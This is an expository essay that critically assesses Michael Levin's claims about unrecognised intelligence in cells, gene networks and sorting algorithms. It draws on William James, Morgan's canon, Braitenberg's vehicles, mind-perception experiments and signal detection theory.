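# Are Intuitions about Intelligence Reliable? Unexpected Competencies in Gene Networks, Sorting Algorithms and Single Cells

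## The question and the ideas it depends on

Intuitions about intelligence are people's quick judgements, made mostly without argument, about which things can learn, remember or solve problems. Most people credit humans and other animals with these abilities, are unsure about insects, and would never think to ask about a single cell, a set of genes or a short computer program. Researchers in basal cognition study learning, memory and decision-making in organisms and tissues without brains. Some of them also look for these abilities in machines and mathematical models, in a broader field called Diverse Intelligence. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, works in both fields and made many of the claims in dispute.

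The main claim is that someone can know all of a thing's parts, or even have built it, and still not know what the whole can do. If so, the feeling that a thing is obviously mindless is not evidence that it is. Sorting algorithms are short procedures for putting a list in order, and computer science students have written them out for decades. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, chose them partly for that familiarity. They suspected that even a thing people designed, and therefore believe they understand completely, might have abilities that nobody has noticed.

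Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the feeling might mislead because people have long practice in spotting intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds through ordinary space, and very little practice with anything else. A cell can cope with a shortage by changing its chemistry, but nobody can watch it do so the way they watch a dog hunt for a ball. Levin calls the resulting habit of overlooking unfamiliar kinds of intelligence "mind blindness". In Craig's interview *Michael Levin*, for the Institute of Art and Ideas, he described the belief that memory and learning occur only in brains as "just an assumption, not an established scientific fact".

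It is hard to deny that knowing the parts of a system does not reveal what the whole will do. Anyone can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon and still have no idea who will win from a given position. Rejecting intuition altogether probably goes too far, since a judgement based on long experience of similar things, such as stones, has some value. Intuition is least useful for unfamiliar things that nobody has tested. Even then, setting it aside only reopens the question and gives no positive reason to think that a cell or a program can do anything clever.

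An observer may see a mind where there is none, as when a driver thinks that the car refuses to start out of spite. This is a false positive, or Type 1 error. A scientist who assumes that some tissue cannot remember, when it can, makes a false negative, or Type 2 error. Zhang and colleagues say that false positives waste effort, while false negatives lead to missed opportunities in engineering and medicine and to serious ethical lapses. Someone who tries to train a thing that cannot learn will discover the mistake if the test is strict, but a false negative can go unnoticed because someone who assumes that a thing cannot learn doesn't test it.

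### Ends, means and goals

The question depends on a definition of intelligence that does not mention brains. Levin and his co-workers take one from the American psychologist William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). James described iron filings that fly to a magnet and stick to it. If a card covers the magnet's poles, the filings press against the card for ever and never pass round its edge. James wrote that Romeo wants Juliet as the filings want the magnet, but if someone builds a wall between the lovers, Romeo climbs over it or finds another way. He keeps the same end and can change his path "indefinitely", while the filings have only one path, and chance determines whether it leads them to the magnet. James made this pursuit of an end, with a choice of means, his criterion for the presence of mind.

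In the modern paraphrase, intelligence is the competency to reach the same goal by different means. It comes in degrees, and an experimenter can test for it by blocking the usual means and seeing whether the subject finds another. Physiologists had already run such tests in James's day. When they put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. If they then amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one. Some physiologists concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose. They argued that a mere mechanism would not switch feet, just as a trigger that fires one barrel of a shotgun does not fire the other when the first is empty. James reported the argument but declined to say whether it was sound.

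James's caution matters because modern users of the definition have dropped part of it. He held that an intelligent agent's idea of an end, before that end exists, helps determine what the agent does. He knew that plant growth and digestion also have useful results, and that most people attribute these to automatic mechanisms. Zhang and colleagues consider only performance, or how well a system moves through a problem space (the set of states it can be in) towards a goal and past obstacles, and not whether the system has any idea of the goal.

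So "goal" also needs a thinner meaning, which comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and organisms. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition. A clock does not, because its orderly movement heads for no particular final state, and neither does a gun, because the purpose belongs to whoever fires it. The torpedo is guided by negative feedback: the gap between its position and the target's controls what it does next, in the direction that closes the gap.

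A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and compares it with a set point, say 20 degrees. It turns the heater on below the set point and off above it. If someone opens a window, the heater runs for longer. Nothing in the future causes the room to approach 20 degrees, and Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished purpose in their sense from the old notion of a cause that comes after its effect.

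*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (TAME; Levin, 2022) builds on this tradition by proposing that experiments decide how much cognition to attribute to a system. Levin looks for whether the system reaches its goal state from different starting points and despite disturbance. Those conditions alone are very easy to meet. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever it is released and returns there after a nudge. Rosenblueth and colleagues would have excluded the marble because it supplies no energy of its own and no error signal steers it, and Levin also speaks elsewhere of spending energy to reach a state. When somebody attributes a goal to a gene network or a list of numbers, it helps to ask which of these conditions it meets.

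A common objection is that thermostats do not have goals. Levin replies that full-blown goals and preferences must have evolved from minimal ones, and that a simple self-correcting circuit is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. This argument shows that human purposes had simpler precursors, but not that each precursor was already a small purpose, just as the ancestors of wings were not all small wings. The minimal "goal" is harmless as a technical term as long as nobody slips the richer meaning back in. Having such a goal also requires much less than intelligence in James's sense. A thermostat with a broken heater keeps signalling for heat and does nothing else, much like the filings against the card.

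Zhang and colleagues define intelligence as problem-solving that an outside observer can check, to keep it separate from the debate about what conscious experience, if any, a system has. A system might pass every test of competence and feel nothing. Whether such competence counts as cognition is also disputed.

### Learning, and what only looks like it

Many of the tests researchers have applied to cells and gene networks come from the study of animal learning, especially classical conditioning. In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Ivan Pavlov (1927) described moving the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so he could count the drops of saliva. Food in the mouth brought saliva within one or two seconds, which is an inborn reflex. But one of his dogs also salivated at the beat of a metronome, which signaled food to that dog. It began to salivate after nine seconds and produced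 eleven drops in 45 seconds.

In the vocabulary that grew out of this work, food in the mouth is the unconditioned stimulus, an input that produces the response before any training. The metronome starts as a neutral stimulus, with no effect on salivation. After it has been paired with food often enough, it triggers salivation by itself and is then a conditioned stimulus. Even the sight of food is a conditioned stimulus. Pavlov reports that a colleague, Zitovich, raised puppies on only milk for a considerable time, and that they did not salivate when he then showed them bread and meat. After they had eaten bread and meat several times, the sight or smell made them salivate.

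An animal that responds to the metronome after training may not have linked the sound with food, because strong stimuli can put an animal on general alert. EBSCO's *Habituation and sensitization* notes that people become more sensitive to soft sounds after a gunshot, and that a laboratory animal reacts more to a light touch after an electric shock. An animal in that state might respond to the metronome because it would respond to nearly anything. To check for this, experimenters usually give a second group the same two stimuli, equally often but well apart in time. If that group responds to the sound as strongly as the group that received the stimuli together, the experimenters have found arousal and have no case for a learned association.

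Habituation and sensitization are simpler because they need only one stimulus. In habituation the response weakens as the stimulus repeats, and in sensitization it grows stronger. (Writers also use "sensitization" for the general alertness just described.) A weakening response is the easiest of these effects to produce and to misread. The standard definition of habituation, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from a 2009 paper by Rankin and colleagues, excludes weakening caused by sensory adaptation, in which the sense organ stops registering the stimulus, or by motor fatigue, in which the muscles tire.

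Habituation and fatigue both wear off with rest, so recovery alone cannot tell them apart. A better test is dishabituation, in which a strong new stimulus restores the response at once. For *Olfactory Jump Reflex Habituation in Drosophila and Effects of Classical Conditioning Mutations*, researchers gave fruit flies repeated puffs of an odour that makes them jump, until they stopped jumping. They then shook some of the flies hard for 75 seconds and tried the odour again. When the puffs had come a minute or more apart, the shaken flies jumped significantly more than flies that had only had time to recover, which exhausted flies could not have done. With shorter gaps the difference vanished, which suggested fatigue, and the researchers stopped using those gaps in later experiments. The shaking may simply have roused the flies, but their muscles must still have been fit for jumping.

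One can also change the stimulus slightly. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* describes an experiment in which rats could switch on a light at the front of their chamber and did so less and less over half an hour. When the experimenters moved the light to the rear, responding rose again. Tired muscles or dulled senses would not explain a recovery that depends on where the light is. *Learning in Plants* lists another feature of habituation that exhaustion would not easily explain, which is that it happens faster with weak stimuli than with strong ones.

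Neurons aren't part of any of these definitions. The conditioning procedure can be tried on anything that takes an input and gives a measurable response. Pavlov thought that a dog without its cerebral hemispheres could never form a conditioned reflex, but that was a finding about dogs. In *Learning in Transcriptional Network Models*, Biswas, Clawson and Levin (2022) try the procedure on mathematical models of genes and proteins. They count as memory any case in which past experience specifically changes future behaviour, whatever the system is made of.

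### Morgan's canon

For over a century, scientists have had a rule against explaining behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one can account for it. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan set out the rule in his 1894 textbook, *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*. His dog opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. It had first lifted the latch by accident and learned the trick from there, though a visitor might have supposed that it understood latches.

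Morgan based the canon on evolution. Higher faculties developed out of lower ones, so a given animal may be at a stage where a higher faculty has not yet appeared, and an investigator has to show that the faculty is present before using it to explain anything. People often take the canon for a version of Ockham's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, but Morgan denied that simplicity is a test of truth. A sudden rift in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the canyon of the Colorado than ages of erosion, and "the dog reasoned it out" is often the simpler explanation of a dog's behavior.

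Morgan also answered the complaint that his rule is ungenerous to animals. He said that thinking too poorly of a neighbour's motives may do the neighbour a grave wrong, but thinking too poorly of an animal's faculties has hardly any such practical consequences. Levin rejects this premise. He holds that "teleophobia", a fear of attributing purposes, produces Type 2 errors that greatly harm medicine, engineering and ethics, and that the canon protects researchers only from Type 1 errors. Bongard and Levin (2023), in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here*, say that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it, and Zhang and colleagues want estimates that are "correct, not just low".

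This is a fair point about the harm each error does, though the claim that the two errors are equally bad is asserted and would have to be argued case by case. It is a weaker criticism of Morgan's canon than it seems. Morgan later added that the rule by no means excludes a higher explanation where there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process, and a well-controlled demonstration of learning in a cell would be such evidence. The canon governs how to interpret a result, while Levin's complaint is strongest about experiments that nobody runs because the answer seems obvious. When somebody does run one, checking for fatigue and arousal applies the canon, because it rules out the lower explanations before anyone infers learning.

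In the survey behind *The hidden side of animal cognition research*, over 70% of the scientists who responded agreed at least somewhat that Morgan's canon is important for interpreting experiments, but many of those who added comments warned against applying it blindly. Morgan was careful with it too. He compared a human studying animal minds to a chronometer that can understand other timepieces only by analogy with its own works, and so gives no opinion on a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum. For him, insects, molluscs and amoebae were like the kitchen clock, and he confined his book to the higher vertebrates, so anyone who cites his canon to declare a cell mindless is claiming more than he did.

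## Moving shapes and simple vehicles: how people judge minds

Psychologists have often studied quick judgements about minds by showing people things without minds. The best-known experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (Heider and Simmel, 1944), used a film about two and a half minutes long. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes out of cardboard and photographed them, moving them slightly between shots. They showed the film twice to each of three groups of undergraduate women.

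The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened. All but one described living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, and the two men fight. The one woman who described geometric shapes still called the large triangle "he" near the end.

The 36 women in the second group were told to treat the shapes as persons and answer ten questions, so their use of human terms means little. But they agreed with each other surprisingly often. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, mean, a bully or something similar, 27 found the disc timid or dependent, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Half thought two men were fighting over a woman. The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. All but two still described human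 actions, but their stories varied far more. One was about a prisoner escaping his executioner, and another was about Man, Woman, Evil and Fate.

Heider and Simmel traced these readings to particular movements. If the large triangle moves up to the small one and stops, and the small one immediately moves off in the same direction, viewers see the large triangle hit the small one. The door moves only when a shape is touching it, so viewers see the shape push the door, never the reverse. When one shape moves behind another, the front one could be leading or the back one chasing, and viewers decide which from the rest of the story. Similarly, people see a chase when a dog runs behind a rabbit through high grass, but they see a small rabbit behind a big one as just following.

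Heider and Simmel's film is good evidence that very little motion is enough to start people talking about motives, but much weaker evidence about what they believe. People often cite it to show that we see minds where there are none. Heider and Simmel said they were testing how viewers' answers depended on what was on the screen, not whether the answers were correct. Their own list of scenes has the triangles "fight", so the viewers largely recovered a plot that the film's makers had put there. And a viewer who calls a triangle a bully need not believe that a piece of cardboard has a mind.

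### Braitenberg's vehicles

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg approached the same habit from a builder's perspective. His book *Vehicles: Experiments in Synthetic Psychology* (1984) describes a series of imaginary machines, each a little more complicated than the last. The ones relevant here have two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one for each wheel. Each sensor is wired to one motor.

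In the first vehicle, each sensor is wired to the motor on its own side, and more light makes the motor run faster. If a lamp stands ahead and to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp. It slows down as the light fades. Braitenberg wrote that you would call this vehicle a coward. If the wires cross, the left sensor drives the right wheel, so the vehicle swings towards the lamp, speeds up as it gets closer and hits it. Braitenberg described this vehicle as "aggressive, obviously".

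The arithmetic is short. Call the two light readings L and R, and let each motor's speed be a base speed plus g times the reading it receives. The vehicle turns left at a rate proportional to the right wheel's speed minus the left wheel's. With straight wires that difference is g(R − L), and with crossed wires it is g(L − R). Crossing the wires reverses the turn. Making g negative, so that light slows the motors, reverses it again and also makes the vehicle slow down near the lamp. That gives four characters:

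| Wires | Effect of light on the motor | Turns | Near the lamp | Braitenberg's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Faster | Away | Speeds up | Coward |
| Crossed | Faster | Towards | Speeds up | Aggressive |
| Straight | Slower | Towards | Slows and stops, facing it | Loves it |
| Crossed | Slower | Away | Slows, facing away | Explorer, open to other lamps |

Braitenberg said that an observer could not help granting "values" and even "knowledge" to a vehicle with four pairs of sensors, for light, heat, oxygen and organic matter. He also reminded readers that the vehicles contain nothing their builders did not put in.

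Some of these descriptions are correct. The "loving" vehicle turns until L equals R, so it steers by negative feedback, like the target-seeking torpedo of Rosenblueth and colleagues. An observer who says it seeks the lamp is right, in the minimal sense of "goal". But it has very little of what James required, the ability to find a second route when the first is blocked. Course notes from the University of Sussex describe how easily these vehicles get stuck in corners as their Achilles heel. An onlooker can't discover this weakness by watching a vehicle that never comes near a corner.

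Braitenberg drew from such cases a law of "uphill analysis and downhill synthesis". Inventing a machine is the easier, downhill direction, because the builder chooses the wiring and then watches what it does. Working out the wiring from behaviour alone is harder. In a passage reprinted on the quotation site Quotewise, he explained that induction has to search for its path, while deduction follows a straight one. Watching alone can also never single out the right mechanism, because many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour.

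He then added a psychological claim, quoted in Swarthmore's *Lab 4* (2007), that when we analyse a mechanism "we tend to over estimate its complexity". The claim does not follow from the logic, because an observer with many candidate mechanisms could just as well pick one that is too simple. The Swarthmore course treated it as a hypothesis to test. Each student had to show three people a group of light-following robots for at least five minutes and note whether the viewers used words like "wants" or imagined more elaborate controls than the robots had.

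People can know how a machine is wired and still describe it as if it had a mind. In *Go Big or Go Home* (2026), roboticists describe Braitenberg-style machines that avoid a predator and then switch to mobbing it "when they see fit". The roboticists designed the switch themselves, so the phrase is presumably shorthand.

Braitenberg's law gives some support to both sides of the dispute about cells and algorithms. Clever-looking behaviour in a cell may need no more than the chemical equivalent of a crossed wire, which is the kind of lower explanation that Morgan's canon favours. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing the book, drew a related lesson, that nature's mechanisms may not be hopelessly complicated. But Braitenberg also said that his machines often do more than their builder planned. He warned that readers would struggle to imagine the variety of behaviour that appears when a motor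 speeds up with more light only up to a point and then slows down. UC Merced's *Little Vehicles Drive Big Ideas About Intelligent Behavior* reports on a later book that needed 250 pages to work out the paths such vehicles can take. A designer who knows every wire may still not know what the vehicle will do, and Levin says the same of sorting algorithms.

### What prompts people to see a mind

Later researchers tried to isolate the cues, one of which is motion without an outside cause. Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism* describes two nearly identical displays. In one, a red circle hits a green circle and knocks it away. In the other, the green circle moves off just before contact, and it immediately looks alive and seems to want to escape.

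Surprise also makes people more likely to see a mind in something. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives the example of a car, which seems mindless while it responds predictably but seems to have a mind of its own when it lurches forward under braking. Bossema, Saunders and Ben Allouch showed people an abstract robotic object and found that expressive movement led them to ascribe more intentions to it, but only when the object behaved surprisingly. This is a concern for anyone who studies unexpected abilities, because a researcher whose simple program has just done something unforeseen is in the kind of situation that leads people to use mental language.

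Evidence is mixed on whether people attribute more of a mind to robots that are more like humans. Science Focus' *Robots need to act more human-like to help us bond with them* reports an experiment in which people saw more thought, intent and emotion in a robot that had acted like a human than in one that beeped and moved mechanically. But Fortunati and colleagues (2021) compared robots of differing human likeness and found that the more humanlike ones did not consistently score higher for mental abilities, and that all the robots scored low. Perhaps a robot's behavior affects these judgments more than its appearance.

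Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, found that people judge minds along two dimensions, not the single one assumed so far. They collected 2,399 completed online surveys about 13 characters, among them a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a fetus, adults, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, and asked which character in each of the 78 possible pairs had more of it. Capacities that rose and fell together formed two groups, which Gray and colleagues named Experience (including hunger, fear, pain and pleasure) and Agency (including self-control, memory, planning and thought). People judged God to have a great deal of Agency and little Experience.

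That separation is useful because Levin and his co-workers say they find memory and problem-solving in cells and networks. A person could grant a cell some memory but deny that it feels anything. The survey didn't test whether people do this, because it included no insects, plants or cells. Respondents judged only which of two characters had more of a capacity, so the results show how people rank minds, not whether they grant them too much or too little. The respondents were also internet volunteers, 78% of them white and 70% Christian.

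Speed is the most relevant cue for Levin's argument. In *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind*, Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) asked 240 people to mark on a 115-millimetre line how much various things appeared to have a mind, and on another line how fast each moved. Humans averaged 108 for mind, the Venus flytrap 32, vines 18, sunflowers 11 and rocks 6. Animals rated close to human speed scored higher for mind than those rated much faster or much slower. An animal's brain weight did not predict its score.

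Animals differ in many ways besides speed, so Morewedge and colleagues then varied speed alone. They showed 63 students films of robots, toy figures and moving shapes at slow, medium and fast rates, and the students attributed the most mind to those moving at roughly human speed. In the last experiment, 94 students watched a purple blob ooze down a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in every version, but the cartoon people behind it moved at its speed, at a third of that speed or at 3.3 times that speed. Students attributed the most mind to the blob when the people matched its speed. The effect was small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and only just reached statistical significance.

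One of the three, Preston, later helped to propose a rival explanation. In *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) showed people videos of slow, average and fast walkers, and found that viewers generally judged the average walkers more favourably. On this account, viewers gave people who walked at a normal speed higher ratings for mind because they thought better of them overall. This is a real problem for another experiment by Morewedge and colleagues, in which students rated walkers partly on competence and intelligence. It is less clear that viewers would like a blob that eats cars more because it moves at the same speed as pedestrians.

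### Do people miss minds as well?

Levin argues that people also make the opposite error and overlook unfamiliar intelligence, partly because of what they can sense. Zhang and colleagues list three obstacles to noticing it: our evolutionary history, our outward-pointing sense organs and the structure of our cognition. In *Bioelectric networks* (2023), Levin imagines a person who could taste their own blood chemistry from moment to moment. He thinks this person would find it natural to recognise the clever things that the liver and kidneys do. He adds that estimating another being's IQ also tests the IQ of the person making the estimate.

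Levin thinks people overlook intelligence in several problem spaces besides the physical one. Each point in gene expression space is a combination of activity levels for all of a cell's genes, and a cell moves between points by turning genes up or down. Each point in anatomical space is a possible body shape. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* gives the example of the planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head. Barium blocks the worm's potassium channels (pores that let potassium through the cell membrane), and its head bursts. The worm then grows a new head that barium does not harm. Someone watching would see the old head replaced but not how the tissue had adjusted. They also couldn't tell whether the cells had searched for a solution or already had a stock response to that kind of damage.

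Gray and colleagues cite Simon Baron-Cohen's *Mindblindness* (1995), a book about autism in which the word refers to difficulty in reading other people's minds. Levin borrows the word for this failure, which he attributes to people in general, for instance in his talk *Against Mind-Blindness*. Nobody doubts that other people have minds, but whether a cell or a gene network has one is in dispute, so Levin's use of the term assumes what he has to prove.

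Some psychological research does support him. Urquiza-Haas and Kotrschal (2015), in a review of how people attribute mental states to animals, report that living beings hold adults' attention more than objects do. Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the bias towards human speed evolved because it was little use to guess the thoughts of something too fast to escape or too slow to matter. If that is right, our ancestors lost little by ignoring whatever went on in a vine, and we may have inherited their indifference.

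The passage in *Bioelectric networks* cites two studies for the claim that people detect agency well in ordinary space, but none for the claim that they miss it elsewhere. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (Fields and Levin, 2022) likewise argues that our innate ability to recognise agency "in unfamiliar guises" lags far behind. *Role of Morphogenetic Competency on Evolution* (2023) also says that we miss it at unconventional scales, but concedes that we readily see a cooperating group as finding its way through a space of who does what, which is not a physical space. So the familiarity of a space may matter more than whether it is physical.

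The blob experiment is the closest thing here to direct evidence, but it falls short. People rated identical behaviour differently, so their ratings cannot all have been accurate. But a cartoon blob has no mind, so the lower ratings were closer to the truth. The experiment shows that an irrelevant cue shifts people's judgement, but not that anyone overlooked an ability that was there. We also cannot say whether 18 out of 115 is too low for a vine without knowing what vines can do.

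Levin also appeals to the attitudes of scientists. In McCormick's 2026 interview, *Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*, he said that nearly everyone agrees that the lowest-level parts of living things should be "nice and stupid". That is one biologist's impression of his colleagues. Cases in which scientists dismissed an ability that later experiments confirmed would be stronger evidence, and some people argue that learning in single cells is one. But such cases can still mislead, because nobody keeps a list of the times when scientists correctly dismissed an ability.

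A proper test would need systems that have a given ability and systems that lack it, in both familiar and unfamiliar settings, and people would have to judge them before learning the results. Psychologists have a standard way to analyse such data, called signal detection theory. Let H be the share of able systems that people correctly call able, and F the share of unable ones that they wrongly call able. Writing z for the conversion of a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, the theory separates two quantities:

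- sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), which measures how well people tell able from unable;
- criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive when they lean towards saying no.

In an invented example, people are asked whether animals and cells have some ability. They say yes for 90% of the animals that have it and 30% of those that don't, which gives a sensitivity of 1.8 and a criterion of −0.4. For cells, the rates are 20% and 5%, which give a sensitivity of 0.8 and a criterion of 1.2. These people would be worse at telling which cells have the ability than they are with animals, and also more reluctant to say yes. Levin's phrase "mind blindness" could mean either problem. Poor sensitivity calls for better instruments or training. People can overcome reluctance by agreeing to say yes more often, but they will then also say yes for more cells that lack the ability.

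Experimenters could also test whether people fail to recognise unfamiliar problem-solving when they see it or simply never see it. Morewedge and colleagues remark that a plant in a time-lapse film might seem to want the sunlight it grows towards. Experimenters could similarly show a cell's changing gene activity as a dot moving across a screen and ask viewers to predict where it will go after a disturbance. Good predictions would mean that people had missed the problem-solving only because gene activity is invisible. The film would need a control, such as a dot that traces a marble rolling into a bowl, because Heider and Simmel's results suggest that viewers might see determination in that too.

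Every version of this test depends on an answer key, a list of what each system can do, compiled independently of anyone's impressions. Watching the systems is not enough to produce this list because, as Braitenberg argued, different mechanisms can behave identically. Someone has to block the cell's usual route or put the vehicle in a corner and record what happens.

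## Testing a system by intervening on it

Levin's framework, TAME, turns this kind of interference into a general method. Levin doesn't list the steps, but the method amounts to five. The experimenter chooses a problem space, guesses which state in it the system tends to reach, blocks the usual way of getting there and watches what happens. Finally, the experimenter keeps whichever description of the system gives the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge.

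Levin's group followed these steps with tadpoles. A tadpole becomes a frog partly by rearranging its face, and biologists had thought that the eyes, nostrils and jaws each make a fixed movement. The problem space is the set of possible facial arrangements, and the supposed goal is a normal frog's face. Levin told Challenger (2023), in the podcast *Cognition all the way down*, that his group made "Picasso tadpoles", with eyes off to the side and nostrils on the back of the head. If the movements were fixed, these tadpoles should have become scrambled frogs. Instead, they tended to become largely normal frogs. The organs took new routes, sometimes overshot and came back, and stopped when they reached the right places.

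This rules out fixed movements and shows that the developing face has a goal in the minimal sense. Levin also made a much stronger claim to Challenger, that the cells internally represent the finished face. An organ that only moved towards a chemical signal from its proper place would also get there from an unusual starting point, as Braitenberg's vehicles find a lamp. An experimenter could try to distinguish the two explanations by moving the source of any such signal and checking whether the face still formed correctly.

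Levin's example from newts is closer to what James had in mind, because the means change, not just the route. In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule is normally a ring of eight to ten cells around a channel. When researchers enlarged the cells, fewer of them formed the ring. When they made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around itself to form the channel, using its internal skeleton instead of the usual signals between cells.

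The method can also yield a negative result. No theory of thermos cognition predicts a thermos's behaviour better than basic thermodynamics does, so there is no need to say that the thermos knows whether to keep soup hot or cold. But Newton's laws alone can't predict where a live mouse at the top of a hill will go next. Levin also gives credit for patience, the ability to move away from a goal temporarily in order to reach it. A dog shows this when it walks around a fence to reach food on the other side, and Zhang and colleagues looked for something similar in their sorting lists.

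### The axis of persuadability

Levin arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability", according to what it takes to change their behaviour. A mechanical clock is at one end. If it runs slow, someone who understands clocks has to open it and adjust the mechanism, because rewards have no effect on it. A thermostat comes next. Its owner can change the temperature of the room by turning a dial, without knowing how the heater works, because the thermostat runs the heater as needed to reach the new set point.

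Animals are further along because they learn. A trainer can use grain to teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts and to press a button for one of them, without knowing anything about neurons. Doing this neuron by neuron would mean reading the bird's visual signals, sorting them and then forcing its muscles to move, which Levin thinks nobody will manage in our lifetimes. Humans are at the far end because a good argument can change what a person wants and plans to do. A patient who reads the evidence about smoking may give it up without being rewired, reset or trained.

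The further a system is along the axis from clocks to humans, the less the experimenter has to know about its internal workings. Levin warns against misplacing a system in either direction. Overestimating its place on the axis leads to attributing hopes and dreams to a thermostat, which is no help to the experimenter, while underestimating it leads to micromanaging parts that could regulate themselves.

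Levin's best evidence that biologists have misclassified a system comes from planarian flatworms. A fragment cut from the middle of a worm normally regrows one head and one tail. His group used drugs to change the pattern of voltages across the worms' tissue. The treated worms still had one head, but when the researchers cut them, the middle fragments grew two. These two-headed worms kept producing two-headed worms when cut again, without more drugs or any change to their genes, until a different treatment restored the normal pattern. Levin concludes that the voltage pattern stores a set point for the body's shape, which his group had in effect changed.

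The experiment shows that researchers can lastingly change a worm's anatomy without editing its genes. It is weaker evidence that the tissue has a set point, because a light switch also stays where someone leaves it, without comparing the state of the room with a target. Levin reports that altered voltages can also produce worms with no head, or with heads shaped like those of other species, so a switch would need several positions to explain the results. To show that the tissue works like a thermostat, someone would have to find a signal that depends on the gap between the worm's present shape and the stored one. Levin also predicted in 2022 that rewards and punishments could train tissues to grow particular structures. His laboratory was still testing this, so the claim that body-building cells belong alongside pigeons as trainable systems was then a hypothesis.

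A system's place on the axis also depends on the observer. If engineers learn to control neurons easily, rewiring might become the simplest way to make a pigeon press a button, and the bird would move towards the clock's end of the axis without having changed. Levin accepts that estimates of agency depend on the observer, though he also writes of finding the "correct" level for a given system. Both statements can hold, because the effect of rewards on pigeons is a fact about pigeons, but the best way to control them depends on which other methods are available and how difficult they are to use.

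### The intentional stance

Levin describes his approach as a variant of the intentional stance, one of three ways of predicting behaviour that the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished. To predict a chess computer's moves, a player could in principle trace the currents in its circuits (the physical stance) or read its program and assume that it runs as written (the design stance). In practice, the player supposes that the computer wants to win and knows the position, and asks what a sensible opponent would do (the intentional stance). Dennett held that if the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further question about whether the system really has beliefs and desires.

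Dennett's test is mainly about prediction, and Levin adds control. Control helps with Braitenberg's problem, which is that observation alone cannot single out a mechanism. In conversation with Challenger, Dennett also recommended interfering with a system by trying to trick it into a mistake, since a mistake shows that the system is using information. Unlike stones, many very simple mechanisms can make mistakes. He called this method "behaviourism on steroids", because the experimenter still studies behaviour but predicts it from the information the system seems to have. Levin offered the two-headed worms as an example of an induced mistake.

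Levin and Dennett (2020), in the essay *Cognition all the way down*, complained that biologists use words like "seeking" when they teach but refuse to use them in their theories. They argued that this caution kept biologists from the most promising hypotheses, much as behaviourism had once kept psychologists from studying hopes and plans. They also rejected the view that humans have real goals while everything else has "only metaphorical 'as if' goals", in a passage quoted in Mind Matters' *Are Our Minds Just an Extension of the Minds of Our Cells?* (2020).

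They did limit their claims about how intelligent cells are. According to the news summary *Time to treat cells as agents with agendas* (2020), they compared cells to "idiot savants" with amazing talents and no insight into them. *Mind Everywhere*, a 2026 restatement of TAME, says more explicitly that the lower forms of intelligence need only persistence and plasticity in pursuing a goal, and that cells are not intelligent in the way humans are.

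Given those limits, the purpose of the argument about metaphor is less clear. *The beginnings of purpose* (2020), a blog post on the essay, notes that biologists may say a plant "wants" animals to eat its seeds but will call this a metaphor if pressed. In the comments, its writer wonders whether the disclaimer has any downside. For Levin and Dennett, the downside is that fewer experiments get done, because people don't test for abilities they regard as figures of speech. That may be true of some laboratories, but a biologist who thinks "goal" is a metaphor could still have scrambled a tadpole's face to see what would happen.

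Another weakness of the argument from usefulness is that false ideas can be useful too. Sadi Carnot worked out the limits of heat engines in 1824 while treating heat as a fluid that is never used up. Bourrat and Barron (2026) give a more measured defence of talk about goals in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*. They say explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about mechanisms, but risk leaving things out. On that view, an experimenter might begin with a goal and then look for the mechanism. Dennett said much the same to Challenger: "In the end, we want to get to mechanism."

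### Borrowing the behaviourists' methods

*Behaviorist approaches to investigating memory and learning* (Abramson and Levin, 2021) is a guide to testing for learning, written for bioengineers who can build new organisms but have never trained an animal. One example is the xenobot, a tiny swimming body made from the cells of frog embryos. Xenobots can get through mazes, but in 2021 nobody knew whether they could learn. They have no brain and no evolutionary history of their own, so an experimenter cannot guess their abilities from those of their relatives.

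Behaviourism suits such cases because it deals with stimuli and responses and makes no assumptions about what lies between them. Levin and Dennett had accused behaviourism of holding psychology back, but one can use its procedures without accepting its ban on talking about minds. Abramson and Levin advise starting by cataloguing how the organism reacts to stimuli such as light, vibration and magnetic fields, each at a range of strengths.

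The next test is for habituation, partly because its results help determine how long later experiments can be. Suppose an experimenter flashes a light until an organism fails to respond ten times in a row, and the test ends after 40 flashes. The organism stopped responding after about 30 flashes, so a conditioning experiment that relies on its response to the light should use no more than about 30.

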